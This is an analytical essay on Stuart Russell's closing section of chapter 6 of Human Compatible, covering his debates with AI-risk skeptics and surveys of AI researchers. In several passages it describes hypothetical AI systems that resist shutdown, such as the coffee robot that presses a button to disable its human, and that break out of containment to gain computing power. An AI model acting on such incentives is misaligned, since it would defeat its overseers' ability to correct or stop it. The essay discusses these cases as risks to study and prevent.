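# Stuart Russell's "The Debate, Restarted": a call for common ground on AI risk

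## What Russell wrote at the end of chapter 6

"The Debate, Restarted" is the closing section of chapter 6 of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019). The book, written for general readers, describes the danger of building machines more capable than people and a way of building them that might avoid it. The section takes up less than two pages (169–170). After spending more than twenty pages rebutting people who dismiss the danger, Russell proposes that the two sides already agree on enough to stop quarrelling and start work. Few writers have discussed the section by name, so its reception is mostly that of the chapter and the book.

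Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and the co-author, with Peter Norvig, of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. Its first edition, in 1995, ended with a section on what would happen if AI research succeeded, though Russell and Norvig came to no firm conclusion. By 2013 Russell thought this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he said the objective of *Human Compatible* was "to reorient the field of AI", so he was writing partly for the colleagues whose arguments he argues against in chapter 6.

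### The ideas the section relies on

Russell uses "superintelligent AI" to mean AI that is far better than humans at making decisions in the real world. The term refers only to competence. In his view, whether such a machine is conscious would make no difference to what it does. The control problem is how people can permanently keep power over machines more capable than themselves.

Russell traces the difficulty to what he calls the standard model, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. A route planner gets a quantity to minimize, and a reinforcement learning system gets a reward function and learns whatever behavior collects the most reward. Russell (2022) points out in *If We Succeed* that control theorists, statisticians and economists set up their problems in the same way. While machines are weak, a badly chosen objective does limited harm, because someone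 notices, resets the machine and tries again.

Russell calls the danger of giving a machine a wrong or incomplete objective the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that this included his food and his family. A very capable machine would achieve such an objective, with a result nobody wanted, and there may be no second try. His example is a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within hours it has read the biomedical literature and picked out millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumor, because that is the quickest way to run the trials and nothing in the objective rules it out. People can't count on switching it off, because a system that is off cures nobody, and a sufficiently intelligent one would take steps beforehand to keep itself running.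 It would need no survival instinct to do this, only an objective and the ability to plan.

The King Midas problem matters to the politics of the debate as well as to the engineering. If the conflict between people and machines comes from bad objectives, getting the objectives right removes the conflict, and nobody has to stop AI research or defeat a hostile machine. Russell makes this point in chapter 6 to researchers who take any mention of risk as a proposal to ban their work.

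### How the chapter gets there

Russell calls the chapter "The Not-So-Great AI Debate" and sorts the objections he has met by type. He uses "denial" for arguments that the risk is not a real problem, such as the remark by Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, that worrying about it is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that when to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on how far off the danger is. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. "Deflection" means accepting that the risk is real but arguing that nothing should be done or said about it. Here he cites Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who told Elon Musk that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars. Russell replies that there will be no benefits unless the risks are controlled, and he points to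 the damage Chernobyl did to the nuclear industry. Later he discusses instant solutions that begin "can't we just", such as sealing the machine in a box from which it can only answer questions. He takes that one fairly seriously, but objects that a system whose objective is to answer accurately would have a reason to break out and get more computing power, and that nobody has yet invented a firewall that is secure even against ordinary humans.

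A short passage on tribalism comes between the deflections and the quick fixes, and the closing section depends on it more than on anything else in the chapter. Russell starts from *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, in which a country has fought a civil war over machinery. One party thinks there is little or no risk that machines will dominate people. The other thinks the risk can't be overcome unless people destroy every machine. Once people have split into these camps, nobody works on keeping machines under control. Russell sees the same thing in the disputes over nuclear power, fossil fuels and genetically modified organisms. Each side refuses to concede even a reasonable point that might help the other, and people who are honest about a problem or a possible remedy look like traitors to their own camp. He had some evidence that AI was going the same way, because in 2016 advisers to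 David Cameron, then the British prime minister, invited him to Downing Street out of fear that the AI debate was starting to resemble the one over modified crops.

Russell concludes that the risks, so far as anyone understands them, are "neither minimal nor insuperable". Each adjective describes the position of one party in *Erewhon*, and he rejects both positions. He adds that avoiding the risks will take substantial work, including rebuilding the foundations of AI.

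### The closing section, step by step

Russell opens with a final criticism of the skeptics, whom he defines as "those who argue that the risk from AI is negligible". He writes that they have not explained why people would necessarily keep control of superintelligent AI, or tried to show that nobody will ever develop it. Anyone who calls the risk negligible needs to argue for one or the other, because the risk is negligible only if such AI never exists or people control it when it does.

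The charge about development is too sweeping, as Russell's own chapter shows. A few pages earlier he mentions philosophers who had revived old arguments that machine intelligence is impossible, and his endnotes name Luciano Floridi and John Searle. The charge fits the panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project, much better. The panel wrote in 2016 that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible and, as Russell complains, gave no argument. The charge about control depends heavily on the word "necessarily". A skeptic who thinks that people will very probably stay in control has not met Russell's demand, and critics have objected to where this places the burden of proof.

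Russell then writes that many skeptics will admit "if pressed" that there is a real problem, even if it is not imminent. This is a larger concession than it sounds because Russell holds, as in his asteroid example, that a distant problem can still call for work now. He gives no names or numbers here. The best support comes earlier in the chapter, where he discusses a 2015 *Popular Science* article whose writer said that real AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence. The writer had relied on four researchers, and according to Russell, all four had told the interviewer that AI's long-term safety mattered.

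Someone who admits to a real problem no longer quite fits the definition of a skeptic that Russell gave one paragraph earlier. He may mean that skeptics take a harder line in public than in private, which would fit what he says about tribes. But the mismatch also means that the agreement he describes next is among people who have already given up the claim that the risk is negligible.

Russell illustrates the agreement with a joke from *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which Scott Alexander had published four years earlier on his blog, Slate Star Codex. In Alexander's telling, the two camps hold the same position but state its two parts in a different order. The skeptics think that although a few bright people should probably start on the preliminary parts of the problem, nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. The "believers", Alexander's label for those who take the risk from superintelligent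 AI seriously, insist that although nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, a few bright people should probably start on the preliminary parts of the problem. Russell quotes the whole passage and says that it sums up the matter "brilliantly", and in an endnote he says it shows an "unsuspected alignment" between the camps.

Whether or not the joke was accurate, the common ground it offers is small. It is an agreement to do a little early research, without panic or a ban. It includes no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, so two people with very different estimates could both accept it.

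Russell could easily accept the joke's rejection of bans in 2019, before calls for pauses became a large part of the debate. He had written in chapter 5 that a ban on general-purpose AI would forgo enormous benefits and would be hard to define or enforce. But he was a little more cautious than the joke suggests. A few pages before quoting it, he describes a 2018 workshop held by his research center at Berkeley, where participants were asked what they would do if they knew for certain that superintelligent AI was less than a decade away. Russell's answer was to persuade developers to hold off on building general-purpose agents that choose their own actions in the real world. Developers would build question-answering systems in the meantime, while researchers worked on making those systems provably safe. This plan relies on persuasion rather than law and lets research continue, but it still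 limits what people build, which the joke doesn't allow for.

Russell writes that he would be happy if the skeptics found an objection nobody could refute, such as a solution to the control problem that was "simple and foolproof (and evil-proof)". He thinks this about as likely as a simple and foolproof solution for cybersecurity, or a simple way to generate nuclear energy with zero risk. He does not explain the comparison, but in both fields people reduce a hazard without ever eliminating it, and hardly anyone concludes that the hazard is imaginary. The phrase "evil-proof" seems to reflect a worry he states more fully elsewhere, that a safe design helps only if people use it. In the 2022 essay he imagines a "Dr. Evil" who removes the safety catch, and he remarks that the world's record against malicious software gives no grounds for optimism.

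Russell concludes from this that it would be better to start on some preliminary aspects of the problem, as Alexander had suggested, than to continue with "tribal name-calling and repeated exhumation of discredited arguments." Russell is offering a truce, but he is also a party to the dispute. The discredited arguments are the ones he has just spent the chapter rebutting, and nearly all of them belong to the skeptics. Still, a skeptic can accept his offer and continue to think that superintelligent AI is a century away and that the King Midas stories are far-fetched.

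People sometimes summarize this by saying that Russell asks everyone to accept that the risk is "nonzero". That fairly describes two of his steps, admitting that there is a real problem and doubting that anyone will find a foolproof answer, but the wording is not his. In the closing section, "zero risk" appears only in the remark about nuclear energy. The summary is also weaker than Russell's own view, given in the passage on tribalism, that the risks are not minimal. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion accepts a nonzero risk but is still a skeptic by his definition.

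The last paragraph leads into the rest of the book. Russell writes that the debate has brought out a conundrum: if people build machines to optimize objectives, those objectives have to match what people want, but nobody knows how to define human objectives completely and correctly. Fortunately, he adds, "there is a middle way", which he develops in chapter 7. He proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off, because someone reaching for the switch is evidence that it is about to do something they do not want. His later essay formalizes this as an "assistance game", in which the human knows the reward function and the robot does not. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible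 reward functions and updates it as the two interact.

Russell's middle way goes beyond the common ground. Alexander's skeptics and believers agreed that a few people should look into the problem, but not that the standard model caused it or that uncertain machines would solve it. Those claims are Russell's own diagnosis and research program, and a reader can accept the agreement without accepting either of them.

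### The magazine version

In October 2019, the month the book came out, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran an adaptation of the chapter, Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. The adaptation has a different ending. It keeps the charge against the skeptics almost word for word but omits Alexander's joke, the admission that skeptics make when pressed, and the comparison with cybersecurity and zero-risk nuclear energy.

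The cut is clearest in one sentence, which in both versions begins by turning away from name-calling and discredited arguments. In the book, Russell continues that "it seems better" to start on some preliminary work, while in the magazine he writes that "the AI community must own the risks and work to mitigate them". Nearly the same words appear on page 160 of the book, in the passage on tribalism, next to "neither minimal nor insuperable", so he did not write that demand specially for the engineers. For *Spectrum* he moved it to the end, where the truce had been. He then says the first step is to recognize that the standard model must be replaced because it is "simply bad engineering".

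Russell was therefore less conciliatory in the magazine than in the book. On page 170 of the book, skeptics need only agree that some early research is worthwhile. In *Spectrum*, skeptics who work in AI have to accept both responsibility for the risks and Russell's account of where they come from.

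## How reviewers and skeptics answered

Among reviewers of *Human Compatible*, Scott Alexander and Kanta Dihal came closest to discussing the closing section itself, because both picked out the joke about skeptics and believers. Alexander, who had written the joke, quotes it in full in his *Book Review* (2020) on Slate Star Codex without mentioning where it came from, and adds, "I couldn't have put it better myself."

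Alexander calls chapter 6 the highlight of "the book-as-artifact", by which he means the book's value as proof that top scientists take AI safety seriously, whatever its contents. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had served this purpose earlier, but Bostrom is a philosopher and his book is full of outrageous scenarios. Alexander thinks Russell defends a much weaker claim than Bostrom does. Russell argues only that AI will become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing, and that maybe we should worry about this. He doesn't assume a sudden takeoff or swarms of nanobots.

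Alexander is not a neutral judge, since Russell quotes him near the beginning and end of the chapter. But his point about the weaker claim helps explain why Russell demands so much of his opponents. A skeptic can reject Bostrom's scenarios by arguing that progress will be gradual, but rejecting "maybe we should worry" requires arguing that there is nothing to worry about.

Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review for *Physics Today*, quotes only the part of the joke about getting a couple of bright people to start work. She led a Cambridge project on how people imagine intelligent machines and considers herself a skeptic. She doesn't object to some very able people working on superintelligence, but she emphasizes "a few". Her main complaint is that too many people write about superintelligence when AI already causes injustice and uses a lot of energy.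 She also thinks global warming or a world war poses a greater danger to today's children, though she gives no figures.

Dihal answers neither of Russell's challenges, and her argument resembles one he lists under deflection, namely that there are more important things to focus on. But she does not say that nobody should work on the problem. She accepts the agreement in the joke as written, and it is limited enough that she can still think Russell wrote about the wrong danger.

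### Whether anyone will build it

In October 2019 two critics questioned whether superintelligent AI could exist at all. One was David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, who reviewed *Human Compatible* for *Nature* and found Russell's account of intelligence inconsistent. According to the Wikipedia article on the book, Russell did not convince him that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. Leslie thought the real control problem was controlling the makers of AI. This doesn't answer Russell's question about controlling the machines, but the two worries are compatible, because a company that nobody can control is more likely to release an uncontrollable machine.

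Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, gave a fuller argument in *The New York Times*. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* she objects to Russell's example of a climate control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by reducing the human population to zero. She argues that this machine is supposed to far exceed any human in general wisdom and social skills, yet it lacks common sense. Mitchell thinks human intelligence is an integrated whole that includes emotions, desires and a sense of self, and that its supposed defects may be part of what makes it general. She borrows the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's question of whether a thinking computer will be able to add fast. Perhaps it won't, because the part that thinks may have no more access to its circuits than people have to their neurons. She also doubts that anyone could simply "insert" goals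 into such a machine. She thinks its goals would develop along with its intelligence, within human society, and that common sense and values would temper how it pursued them.

Mitchell's argument addresses both of Russell's challenges. She argues that a superintelligence without human limitations may be a myth, and that general intelligence would bring some restraint with it. She presents this as a belief and writes, "I can't prove it." One weakness is that a computer with human limitations could still use a calculator, as people do when they can't do a sum in their heads. In chapter 6, Russell had already answered a similar argument about restraint from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He replied that a machine might know it is causing problems for people and still have no objective that makes those problems count. Mitchell would say that a generally intelligent machine could not be so indifferent.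 But people are the only generally intelligent beings we can study, and some people are that indifferent.

Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made a different case against superintelligence in a debate with Russell on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He said that in many discussions one could replace "superintelligence" with "magic" and the sentences would read the same. He doesn't believe intelligence is a single quantity that runs from squirrels to humans and could keep going. Russell replied that it doesn't have to be, since nobody would choose to be a chimpanzee even though chimpanzees have better short-term memory than people.

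Russell then described how researchers might get from games to the real world. Machines already outplay people at Go, where a player sees the whole board, knows all the rules and has a couple of hundred legal moves each turn. In the real world much is hidden, the rules have to be learned, and a plan of several years involves trillions of muscle movements. Researchers try to remove Go's restrictions one at a time while keeping the machine's decisions superhuman. He called the result "conceivable" but would not go as far as "plausible", though he was reasonably confident of superintelligent AI by the end of the century.

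Pinker's best reply, late in the conversation, was that the scenarios need a machine that can predict how billions of people will react and that has learned physics faster than experiments can run. He argued that the complexity that stops engineers from foreseeing every failure would also limit the machine. Russell agreed that some scenarios were "nonphysical", such as a machine that predicts a person's life to the millisecond a hundred years ahead, but he did not think serious harm required that much power.

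Skeptics did try to meet the second challenge, and Floridi and Searle, the philosophers in Russell's endnotes, had done so before he wrote. Russell's claim that skeptics had "not even tried" is partly defensible because these two arguments may fail, though they still count as attempts. Searle's Chinese room argument imagines a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for arranging symbols, without understanding a word. If the argument works, it shows that the machine lacks understanding but not that its answers are bad, and Russell's definition of superintelligent AI requires only good decisions. Floridi's argument, according to Russell, rests on the incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. That limit on formal systems would protect people only if human thinking somehow escaped it.

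The claim that superintelligent AI is impossible looks much weaker in late 2026 than it did in 2019. AI systems have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are not yet superintelligent in Russell's sense, but anyone who still thinks superintelligence is impossible needs to explain what will prevent it.

### Fetching the coffee

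The longest argument about control took place on Facebook. In September 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, which humans got from evolution, a process AI never had to go through. When LeCun posted the article, Russell and others objected, and a reader preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself and gain resources.

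Russell offered a toy example, a Markov decision process, which is a mathematical model of an agent choosing actions to maximize its reward. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1 and the human would otherwise switch the robot off with probability *p*, the robot can expect a reward of 1 − *p* by leaving the human alone. It can expect 1 by pressing the button, if pressing carries no penalty and always works. The robot should therefore press the button whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

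Zador questioned whether attacking people is the robot's best plan, since it risks retaliation, perhaps from "protector robots" built for the purpose. In the example, if retaliation stops the robot with probability *q*, pressing is worth 1 − *q*, and the robot should press only when *q* is smaller than *p*. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have endless alternatives to killing, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem. He also said that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

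Russell's example refutes LeCun and Zador's published claim that a machine needs human-like drives to be dangerous. But it doesn't show how often attacking people would be worthwhile for a real machine. In his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had worked at Russell's center for two summers, made this criticism of everyone in the debate. He wrote that they should have been debating the probability that seeking power is the best strategy, given the real world and the objectives a machine is likely to have.

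LeCun argued that people would stay in control. He wrote that a robot sent to fetch coffee has no more reason to protect itself once the coffee arrives. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, and incompetent not to have a way of adding new ones. He added that physics limits any machine, and that even a virus can kill something far more intelligent than itself. He also claimed that a second machine built only to stop the first would win every time with similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones. This last claim comes closest to the guarantee Russell wanted, but LeCun gave no evidence for it, and somebody would have to control the second machine too.

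Russell replied with an example from LeCun's own company, Facebook, which LeCun had said stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell said it stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, which competent people had put into a system that reached billions. LeCun found this unremarkable because the company had corrected the bad side effects once they appeared. The episode supports Russell's point that competent people can deploy a bad objective, but also LeCun's that people can notice and change one. LeCun said they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system with enough power to threaten everyone and a bad objective that nobody could modify.

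LeCun also wrote that existential threats have to be designed as such. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, because nobody designed fossil fuel companies to endanger the human race. He treats such a company as a machine maximizing profit, and he used the comparison again with Pinker. Pinker had a simpler explanation, which was that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. The comparison shows that pursuing a fixed objective can do enormous harm without malice, but it is weaker evidence about machines because a company consists of people who are subject to laws.

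The skeptics conceded a fair amount. LeCun agreed that designing good objectives is hard, that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and that people would make mistakes. Zador agreed that value alignment, or getting a machine's objectives to match human values, was important and unsolved. Russell conceded less, but he acknowledged that Facebook had been able to reset its objective, and he limited his argument to machines with fixed, known objectives. LeCun objected that almost no AI system of the time pursued objectives on its own in the real world, and that without a design for one they were arguing about "the sex of angels". That objection is much weaker now that companies run AI agents on long tasks with little supervision.

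The evolutionary argument has lasted better, though skeptics are no longer the only ones who make it. The Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) discusses three researchers, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who also want more evolutionary thinking in the debate. They believe that AI able to evolve might become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. If the drive to dominate comes from natural selection, LeCun and Zador's reassurance holds only while people keep AI systems from competing and reproducing.

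Pinker's arguments about control overlapped with LeCun's. He said that an iPhone does nothing to stop its owner from dropping it in a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony. The bee is a poor counterexample, because Russell claims that a machine will protect itself when survival serves its objective, and the bee's death serves the colony. Pinker's objection to the King Midas stories was stronger. He said that even a car comes with brakes and a catalytic converter, and asked why anyone would give a superintelligent machine one crude goal and control of the planet without testing it.

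Russell called the contrast between one goal and many a red herring. However many goals a machine has, they add up to a ranking of possible futures, and the ranking will leave something out. Nobody lists the color of the sky among human values, but people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. An optimizer tends to push whatever is missing from its objective to an extreme if that helps even slightly with the goals that are included. Testing might not catch the problem either. Intel tested its Pentium chip extensively and still missed a bug in the arithmetic circuitry.

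Pinker granted that a super-optimizer with a single goal "would be a menace", but said it would also be obviously unintelligent. He allowed that he might have overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. Russell conceded that, as a forecast, he did not find it "particularly plausible that we will be destroyed by superintelligent AI". He expected early warnings, after which people would either solve the problem or put strong restrictions on further development. Russell's optimism sounds close to Pinker's view but depends on people paying attention to the danger, which Pinker thought too many clever people were already doing.

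### How much a skeptic has to prove

Russell asks too much of somebody who calls the risk negligible when he demands a reason why people will "necessarily" keep control. People say the risk of a bridge collapsing is negligible without proving that it can't happen. In a *Popular Science* article, *We're told to fear robots*, Pinker wrote that nobody can prophesy that a cataclysm will never happen and offered "no such assurance". By Russell's standard that is a failure to explain, although Pinker was making a claim about probability.

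Russell hasn't met the standard himself. He told Pinker that he wants people to keep power over AI forever, however capable it becomes, and called this "a big ask". His own proposal, machines that are uncertain about human preferences, could also fail, for example if a machine changed people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He is in a better position than the skeptics only because he doesn't call the risk negligible.

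The usual reply is that even a small probability matters when the stakes are this high. During the Facebook debate, Yoshua Bengio, another deep learning pioneer, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem, while Russell was not. Neither skeptic had given a number. If the other 0.1% meant human extinction, the expected loss would be nearly eight million lives, counting only people alive at the time, which few people would call negligible. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, the expected loss would be about eight lives, and Dihal's complaint about priorities would be hard to answer.

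Some writers count everyone who might ever be born, which makes even the second figure enormous. Pinker objects that this reasoning would justify spending any amount on any danger that isn't logically impossible, such as the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. He also argues that attention has downsides, because fear held back nuclear power, and smart people who worry about AI could be working on climate change or pandemics. Russell asks in return whether Pinker would want a safety review if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding the gerbils. This answer is better than multiplying by the size of the future, because when a large industry is trying to build the thing, there is reason to think the probability isn't tiny.

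Both sides therefore need to support their claims. Skeptics don't need to prove their case, but "negligible" is a strong claim when everyone's life could be at stake, and it needs better support than the observation that designers would have to be stupid. Russell needs to give some account of how likely disaster is, and he gives none in the chapter. He comes closer to the right standard in his *IEEE Spectrum* article, where he says that the culture of safety consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them. An engineer can point to a plausible failure without knowing its exact probability. Anyone who wants to dismiss it then has to explain why it won't happen or is too unlikely to matter.

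### "Instantly regrettable" remarks

Russell titles one part of the chapter "Instantly regrettable remarks". It contains arguments from well-known AI researchers, such as the claim that horses are stronger than people and nobody has to prove that horses are safe. He includes refutations but calls them "quite unnecessary". Later he attributes colleagues' arguments to tribalism and lists "mutual distrust and denigration" among its symptoms. A colleague who recognized one of the remarks might well see the heading as an example of such denigration.

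Reactions to the chapter from Russell's own side support this complaint. Alexander enjoyed the "slightly troll-ish" treatment and wrote that Russell gives bad counterarguments "the contempt they deserve". Turner's *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* (2019) praises Russell's charity toward people who disagree with him, but Turner wishes in a footnote that he had been "more polite with LeCun". LeCun complained on Facebook that Russell had called him stupid in *Vanity Fair*. Russell had not used that word in the passage LeCun quoted, but what he said was nearly as harsh. He called LeCun's view "simply and mathematically false" and said that people had explained this to LeCun "in very simple terms". Russell also changed the Facebook story in his own favor when he retold it to Pinker. In his version LeCun admits that clicks were "the incorrect objective", but in the transcript Russell says so, in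 answer to his own question.

Russell also has a good defense. He leaves out the researchers' names and acknowledges that thoughtful people can say things they would later retract when their life's work is threatened. If eminent people were making these arguments in public, somebody had to answer them, and the one about horses would have been no stronger if he had been more polite. At the start of the chapter, he also says that reasonable objections might exist and that he hopes readers will contribute to the debate. Just before the closing section, he finds "useful clues" in what Brooks and Pinker say. He explains that a machine ignoring obvious human displeasure seems stupid because people care about what others want and know that they don't fully know what it is. He does more with his opponents' objections than most authors do, building his own proposal on those two traits.

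Skeptics replied despite the chapter's tone, and LeCun and Zador argued with Russell at length. Turner doubted that the exchange had significantly changed anyone's mind. Russell's conversation with Pinker was friendlier, and in it he volunteered his doubts about the worst outcome. He ended by telling Pinker that it had been great fun and that he looked forward to doing it again.

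## Whether skeptics and believers agree that there is a problem

Russell's claim that many skeptics admit a real problem when pressed needs more support than the four researchers behind the *Popular Science* article. The obvious place to look is the Slate Star Codex post he took the joke from. Alexander wrote it in May 2015 because journalists kept quoting the same few skeptics, usually Ng and LeCun, as if they spoke for the whole field. Most of the post lists eminent researchers who expected superhuman AI fairly soon, thought it extremely dangerous, or both. Alexander worried that the list would make the field look divided, so he argued that skeptics and believers actually agreed about when human-level AI would come and what to do in the meantime.

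### Alexander's two "non-disagreements"

Alexander found skeptics repeating that AI was nowhere near human intelligence and had no obvious path to it. He agreed, and said the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. He cited a 2014 survey in which AI researchers, on average, expected a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Nick Bostrom, who helped run the survey, thought it would take significantly longer. So people can worry about AI without thinking it is close, as Russell's asteroid analogy also shows.

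That doesn't show the two camps agreed about timing, though. Alexander's list includes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who had predicted human-level AI in the mid-2020s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec. According to the blurb for one of his books, Moravec expected robots to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's evolutionary heirs. Legg disagreed with the skeptics about the date, and Moravec doesn't sound alarmed, so the joke overstates how united the people on the list were.

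Alexander offers two quotations as evidence that skeptics and believers agree on what to do. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, people needed to think about it, design precautions and write guidelines. He compared this to the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s, which began work before genetic engineering was widespread, and added that "we have quite a bit of time". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom reporters also often quoted as a skeptic, told NPR that the stakes were high enough to justify some time and effort even if the chance of such scenarios was low.

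Both men say "even if", accepting that a little work would be worthwhile at a low probability without saying that the probability is higher. This is decent evidence that some prominent skeptics would support early research, and weaker evidence that they thought there was a real problem. Alexander also quotes Russell saying that senior people who had never voiced concern in public were privately taking the issue very seriously. That fits the phrase "if pressed", but Russell is reporting conversations with people he doesn't name.

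Russell leaves out Alexander's caveat, near the end of the post, that there are "very serious differences of opinion in how quickly we need to act". Some people think it is safe to deal with the problem when it arrives. Others fear a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves so quickly that events get out of control, and they want the preparatory work done beforehand. Alexander complains that he sees too little evidence that most AI researchers with opinions even understand this possibility.

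The caveat considerably weakens the joke's point. Just before the joke, Alexander had said that the real difference between the camps was "about when we should start preparing". People who disagree about when to start can hardly agree to start now, unless "preparing" means much more than having a couple of bright people work on the problem. He probably meant something like this, but the joke is easier to remember without that distinction. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, a short piece for the Future of Life Institute, also quoted the joke without the caveat and concluded that researchers agree "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good".

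### Pressing a skeptic in public

In 2016 Russell had a chance to challenge a skeptic, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni had written in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity. His evidence was a one-question survey about when superintelligence would arrive. In it, 67.5% of respondents chose "more than 25 years", which Etzioni called "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He inferred that these respondents saw no threat.

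In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Russell had taken part in the survey and picked "more than 25 years". Etzioni had therefore counted one of the most worried people in the field as evidence that the field wasn't worried. They added that by the same logic people should ignore climate change.

Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell preferred a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, which Bostrom had used. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is better evidence than Etzioni's because the question was at least about harm. But the figure combines extinction with outcomes that are merely more bad than good, so a researcher who feared only mass unemployment could be part of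 that majority.

The magazine printed a reply from Etzioni, who said he was delighted they agreed that they should avoid personal attacks and judge claims about AI risk by data, and that the media had misrepresented what Bostrom's work implied. He apologized for having quoted an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He wrote that they differed on many details of the arguments and that "time will tell".

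Etzioni never says in his reply that superintelligent AI is a real problem. Dafoe and Russell claimed that he had acknowledged the risks before, but they didn't quote him doing so. His apology is a small success for anyone who dislikes tribal name-calling, but the exchange did not support Russell's view of what skeptics admit under pressure.

### What researchers have said in surveys

In surveys since 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and her colleagues have shown thousands of AI researchers a short version of Russell's King Midas argument and asked whether it points to an important problem. In the October 2023 round, 41% called the problem very important and another 13% put it among the most important in the field, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Most also thought it harder than other problems in AI. These results are the best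 support for Russell's claim that skeptics and believers agree there is a problem, though the respondents had just read a brief version of his reasoning.

The same researchers did not generally think that working on the problem now was more valuable than working on something else. They had been blunter in 2016, when 63% rated work on Russell's problem as less valuable or much less valuable than work on other problems in the field, and only about 8% rated it as more valuable, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Alexander's caveat about urgency describes these answers better than his joke does.

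Support for safety research in general has been higher. Grace (2022) found that 69% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think that safety should be a higher priority than it is and still rank other problems above it.

The surveys also asked for probabilities. The journal version of the 2023 results (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Although 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Hardly anyone would call a 5% chance of extinction negligible, so by Russell's definition many of these optimists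 were not skeptics.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported critics' objection that asking people for the probability of extinction encourages them to treat it as a serious prospect. Other critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, answers this suspicion well. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had given the subject little or no thought gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This doesn't fully answer the objection about wording, since people who have thought little about a question are probably the easiest to influence. Grace ran another round in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" when she wrote the FAQ, so the published figures predate most of what AI can do now.

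A team at University College London seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers "Our survey suggests not". The survey, which O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe in *What are AI researchers worried about?* as probably the largest of its kind, had 4,260 respondents in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of them saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each and 9% saw more risks. Only 4% of the people the team contacted replied, against 15% for Grace's 2023 round. But the difference in findings can be explained without the response rates, because someone who thinks the benefits of AI outweigh the risks may still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, as Grace's optimists did.

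None of this explains why researchers disagree. In an early attempt to find out, Grace (2017) reported that most of the 118 people who answered one question in the 2016 round thought concerns about AI risk rested largely on misunderstandings of AI research. She suspected that researchers also misunderstand the people who are worried, because they tend to assume that nobody should worry about a danger decades away and so suppose that anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon. Etzioni made a similar assumption when he took distant dates as a sign that nobody was worried.

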